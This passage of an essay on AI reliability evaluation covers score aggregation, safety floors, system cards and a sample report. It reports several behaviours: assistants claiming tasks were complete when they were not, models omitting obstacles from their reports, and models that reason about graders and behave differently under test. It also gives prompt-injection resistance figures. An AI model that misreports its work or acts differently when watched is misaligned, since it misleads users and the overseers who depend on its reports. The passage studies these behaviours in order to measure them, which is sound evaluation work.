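| Never disclose | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Either is acceptable | No target | 0.21 | None | Undefined |

The variance is 0.21 in every row, but the same runs can count as mostly steady error, mostly unsteady error or no error at all. Hägele and colleagues had this problem when they let the models reply freely to the safety questions instead of choosing from answer options. There was no single right reply to measure against, so they converted the replies to embeddings and reported only the variance of the embeddings, which increased with the length of the reasoning.

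The target itself can also be wrong. Hägele and colleagues note that bias can arise because a model misses the goal it was trained on or because that goal differs from what its developers intended. They believe the second problem was negligible in their tests, but worry that it could dominate as models become more capable. Evaluations can have the same problem. If a scoring rule accepts a vague warning about incomplete work as disclosure, an assistant that ends every message with that same warning has no bias and no variance under the rule.

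## Combining scores and reporting the result

A full evaluation produces several scores for one system, but a manager or customer often wants a single number. Suppose system A scores 0.95 on repeated prompts, 0.90 on reworded prompts and 0.40 on the match between its words and its actions. System B scores 0.75 on all three.

| Rule for combining the scores | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
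| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.825 | 0.75 | A |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.75 | B |

A wins if the match between words and actions gets less than 30% of the weight, and B wins if it gets more than about 36%. Between those values, the winner depends on how the evaluator divides the remaining weight.

### Matching the rule to the decision

A weighted average suits a buyer who can put a price on each kind of lapse. Suppose a result that doesn't repeat costs $5 to redo, a failure on a reworded request costs $3, and a broken promise costs $2. If the rate of each kind of lapse equals the gap between its score and a perfect score, A's lapses cost $1.75 per use on average and B's cost $2.50. If instead a broken promise costs $5 and an unrepeatable result costs $2, A's lapses cost $3.40 and B's still cost $2.50. The weights in the table express the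 same prices, so a buyer has to be able to justify the prices to justify the weights.

The lowest score is the better guide when strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. A user who relies on the assistant's promise to report unfinished work gains nothing from its stable answers to reworded prompts. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If three scores each have a true value of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.05, the lowest will average about 0.71. With ten such scores it will average about 0.67, so a system can look worse just because someone tested it in more ways.

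To decide whether to release a system, an evaluator can set a minimum that each score must meet. With a minimum of 0.70 for all three scores, B passes and A fails. The evaluator can still use a weighted average to choose among the systems that pass.

All these rules assume that the scores share a scale. If the score for repeats is pairwise agreement on a yes-or-no behaviour, a system that chose by coin flip would score 0.50. Correcting for chance lowers A's score from 0.95 to 0.90 and B's from 0.75 to 0.50. With equal weights, this correction alone puts A ahead, 0.73 to 0.67.

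### Failures that an average hides

Suppose one assistant violates a rule in 1% of runs in every situation, and another violates it in every run of 1% of situations. Both follow the rule 99% of the time.

| | 1% of runs everywhere | Every run of 1% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that follow the rule | 99% | 99% |
| Agreement between two runs of one situation | 0.98 | 1 |
| Chance that a failed case fails again | 1% | 100% |
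| Chance of seeing no violation in 100 situations, run once each | 37% | 37% |
| Chance of seeing no violation in 10 situations, run ten times each | 37% | 90% |

Rerunning the failed cases shows whether the assistant's violations are scattered or concentrated in particular situations. If they are scattered, the developer needs a check on every run, such as software that compares the closing message with the log of opened files. If they are concentrated, the developer can fix the failure in those situations or have a person handle them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly point out that, of two equally accurate models, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allows targeted debugging and safe use with guardrails, while one that fails on different tasks each time does not.

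Someone who uses the assistant with scattered violations 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation. Most users of the assistant with concentrated violations may never see one, but someone whose daily work involves the situation where it fails will see one every time.

Measuring rare failures also takes many runs. If an evaluator sees no violations in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation.

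### Why safety stays outside one overall score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of scores for outcomes, sequences of actions and use of resources. Robustness is the average of scores for technical faults, changes to the environment and reworded prompts. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so if it rose by 0.30 and nothing else changed, the overall score would rise by only about 0.03.

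They leave safety out of this average because severe violations are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would lose almost nothing. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where a violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, an agent that began to commit high-severity violations in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

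Keeping the safety score separate solves only part of the problem, because the score is an average. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also count the violations at each severity level, and a release decision should use those counts. They acknowledge that an AI judge identified the violations, which adds errors.

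They also warn that developers can game such metrics by raising the scores without fixing the causes of failure. For example, a developer could improve an agent's resource score by making it stop after the same number of steps every time, even if it leaves more work undone. A single average makes gaming easier because developers can raise it by improving whichever score takes the least effort. System A's developer could raise the system's equal-weight average from 0.75 to 0.78 by perfecting its response to reworded prompts, without making its actions match its words any more often.

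### When one score improves and another gets worse

In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) tested 26 models on Korean-language dilemmas from student life. Their similarity score compares the embeddings of repeated answers and has a maximum of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.972 when prompted to list facts, assumptions and feelings before deciding. When Lee and Park then put an earlier answer into a second prompt, the model's decision differed from the earlier one in 82% of matched cases.

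The high similarity is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because two answers to the same dilemma share much of their content even if they recommend different actions. Models typically scored about 0.95 without the special prompt. The 82% also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the earlier answer, since some decisions would have differed anyway. In 12 newer models, decisions differed in 38.5% of matched cases without the earlier answer and 6.9% with it, while the similarity score fell slightly, from 0.974 without it to 0.966 with it.

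Another of their experiments shows how tracking a single score, such as similarity, could lead a developer to choose the wrong prompt format. One format made the models fill in labels such as time, place and participant. Compared with free-form answers, it raised average similarity from 0.952 to 0.962, but it also raised the share of changed decisions from 8.0% to 41.9%.

Lee and Park therefore report several metrics instead of one. Their metrics measure consistency, not correctness, so some of the changed decisions may have been improvements. One of the two researchers has also applied for patents on the method they recommend. *Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) describes a similar conflict between scores. Under adversarial prompts, smaller models became more accurate but less stable, and an average of the two measures could have shown no change.

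### Setting floors before the test

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard report for AI agents at banks and other financial firms. In it, the firm claims only that the agent is reliable at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated area of work, for stated actions and under stated controls. The firm reports each metric separately and must set minimum scores before testing. If the agent falls below a safety minimum, the firm can't issue the report, however high the agent's average performance.

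One of their examples is an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime and drafts a recommendation for an analyst. Its floors include never fabricating facts in a draft and never trying to file a report with a regulator. The claim expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

The proposal also uses a minimum, but applies it to the strength of the evidence. A firm can describe its agent from documents (level 1), test it (level 2) or have an independent assessor test it (level 3). If the evidence for permitted actions is at level 3 and the evidence for controls is at level 1, the headline level is 1. The minimum prevents strong evidence about one part of the claim from making an untested part seem more credible.

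A floor of "no violations" means little without a required number of runs. An agent that violates a rule in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of passing a test of 20 runs (0.95²⁰), but less than a 1% chance of passing one of 100. A firm that wants its agent to pass would therefore have a reason to test it less. Hsu and colleagues include the number of runs in the test plan, but do not specify how many a firm needs when behaviour varies or errors are serious. Their paper is a working draft, and they have not yet shown which of its measures predict real incidents.

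The right floor also depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that someone who reviews an agent's output may find it useful even if one task in ten goes wrong without warning, but that the same failure rate may be unacceptable if the agent acts alone.

### The case for a single number

A buyer who compares 15 systems on 12 metrics faces 180 numbers and will combine them somehow, perhaps by remembering only the most striking ones. Publishing the weights behind a combined score at least lets other people see and challenge the trade-offs. Buyers need a common figure. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that AI companies often test different things, and use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark. They condensed the published information into Pokémon-style cards to make the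 models easier to compare.

A single number also makes it easier to track changes over time. The average of three independent scores with standard errors of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.029, so a small improvement across all three may be detectable in the average but not in any one score. Rabanser and colleagues used their overall score to show that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Such comparisons are valid only if the tests and weights stay the same.

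A test can rank models usefully even if it doesn't accurately predict how often they will misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how someone will grade them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overestimated how often they would misbehave. But models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A buyer could therefore use such a test to choose between models, but not to reliably predict how many violations to expect.

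In procurement, a buyer can use a single number to choose between bids, but only if every bidder faced the same test. Hsu and colleagues allow comparative grades only for agents tested in a shared environment. The buyer should also publish the separate scores and check whether other reasonable weights would change the winner. If one system is at least as good as its rivals on every score and better on some, no choice of positive weights can put a rival ahead, but if the systems resemble A and B, the winner depends on the weights.

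### How system cards report behaviour across settings

AI companies publish system cards, reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate results for different kinds of harmful request, users under 18, and agents that take actions. It also includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

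The card combines scores differently depending on the attack. In tests where an attacker adapts over several turns, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. For malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other outside material, it reports the share of single attempts the model resists, which rose from 96.23% for the older model to 99.79% for Astra. If attempts were independent, Astra would resist 100 in a row about 81% of the time and the older model about 2% of the time. The average suits a customer who wants to know how often a single attack works, but the stricter rule is more suitable when attackers can keep trying.

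Many of the scores do not show a customer how often the model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main safety tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and ran them without the additional safeguards in its products. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic and that readers generally shouldn't compare them with scores in older cards. Some of the results have 95% intervals. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

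Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 also separates results by setting. It reports resistance to hidden instructions separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, and its behavioural audit has a section on misleading users. But the summaries of such cards can be much broader. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on its automated audit, where it scored better than three other Claude models. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, however, Opus 5 claimed that its review was complete in most of the runs where it had missed files. A model can improve on its predecessors across a broad audit and still report unfinished work badly.

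A later OpenAI card shows the same problem within one summary. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that its two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". An average over the evaluations could have hidden this regression. It may be the most important result in the card for someone who relies on an assistant to report unfinished work, and OpenAI deserves credit for putting it in the overview.

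The coverage of OpenAI's tests is still incomplete, and the company says it is working to extend them to more harnesses, realistic research work and longer interactions. A score for a whole category also can't show whether failures are scattered or recur on the same prompts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the AI evaluators in Anthropic's tests came largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

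### A model report

A short report on the assistant could look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | When the assistant stops with part of a task undone, its closing message names that part, whatever the wording of the request |
| System | Version 3.2 in the desktop product, with its usual instructions, tools and temperature |
| Contexts | 100 tasks in each of four situations, each task with one part that the assistant can't finish |
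| Runs | 1,200: each task twice in its original wording and once reworded |
| Labels | Two people read every closing message and settled their disagreements |
| Floor, set before the test | The 95% interval for the disclosure rate must lie entirely above 0.80 in each situation |
| Validity | Three months, or until the model, instructions, tools or harness change |

The next table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

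| Situation | Disclosure rate | Same result when repeated | Same result when reworded | Assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File review | 0.95 (0.89–0.98) | 0.93 (0.86–0.97) | 0.92 (0.85–0.96) | 0.95 |
| Travel booking | 0.90 (0.83–0.94) | 0.86 (0.78–0.91) | 0.85 (0.77–0.91) | 0.95 |
| Spreadsheet clean-up | 0.85 (0.77–0.91) | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) | 0.78 (0.69–0.85) | 0.90 |
| Programming | 0.30 (0.22–0.40) | 0.68 (0.57–0.77) | 0.65 (0.54–0.75) | 0.85 |

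The disclosure rates use only the first run of each task, which keeps the runs independent. For the forecasts, the evaluator asked the assistant in separate conversations how often it would disclose unfinished work, then averaged its answers. Rewording a task changed the result only slightly more often than repeating it did, so there is little sign that the wording matters.

Programming is the worst situation, with a disclosure rate of 0.30, and the assistant's forecast there is too high by 0.55.

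All the refusals and missing answers in the first runs were in programming. The assistant refused four tasks, and six runs ended without a closing message. It disclosed the unfinished work in 27 of the other 90 runs, which gives the rate of 0.30. The rate would be 0.37 if it had disclosed the unfinished work in all ten missing runs, and 0.27 if it had done so in none. Programming falls below the floor in either case. The programming scores for repeated and reworded prompts cover the 80 tasks in which all three runs produced a closing message.

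The evaluator also counted how often the assistant claimed to have finished everything, because users are likely to act on such a claim. In the first runs, it did so 21 times in programming, twice in spreadsheet work and never in file review or travel booking. With 100 runs in each situation, a count of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

These results support a separate decision for each situation:

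- File review passes the floor, so the company can tell users to expect a notice about unread files in most cases, but not in all.
- Travel booking also passes. A false claim could leave someone without a hotel room, so the product should check each claim against the booking system before it shows the message.
- Spreadsheet clean-up has not passed, because its interval extends below 0.80. A new test with about 250 tasks could settle the matter if the rate stays near 0.85.
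- Programming fails. Until the developer fixes it and repeats the test, the product should build its own list of unfinished parts from the log and show it to the user.
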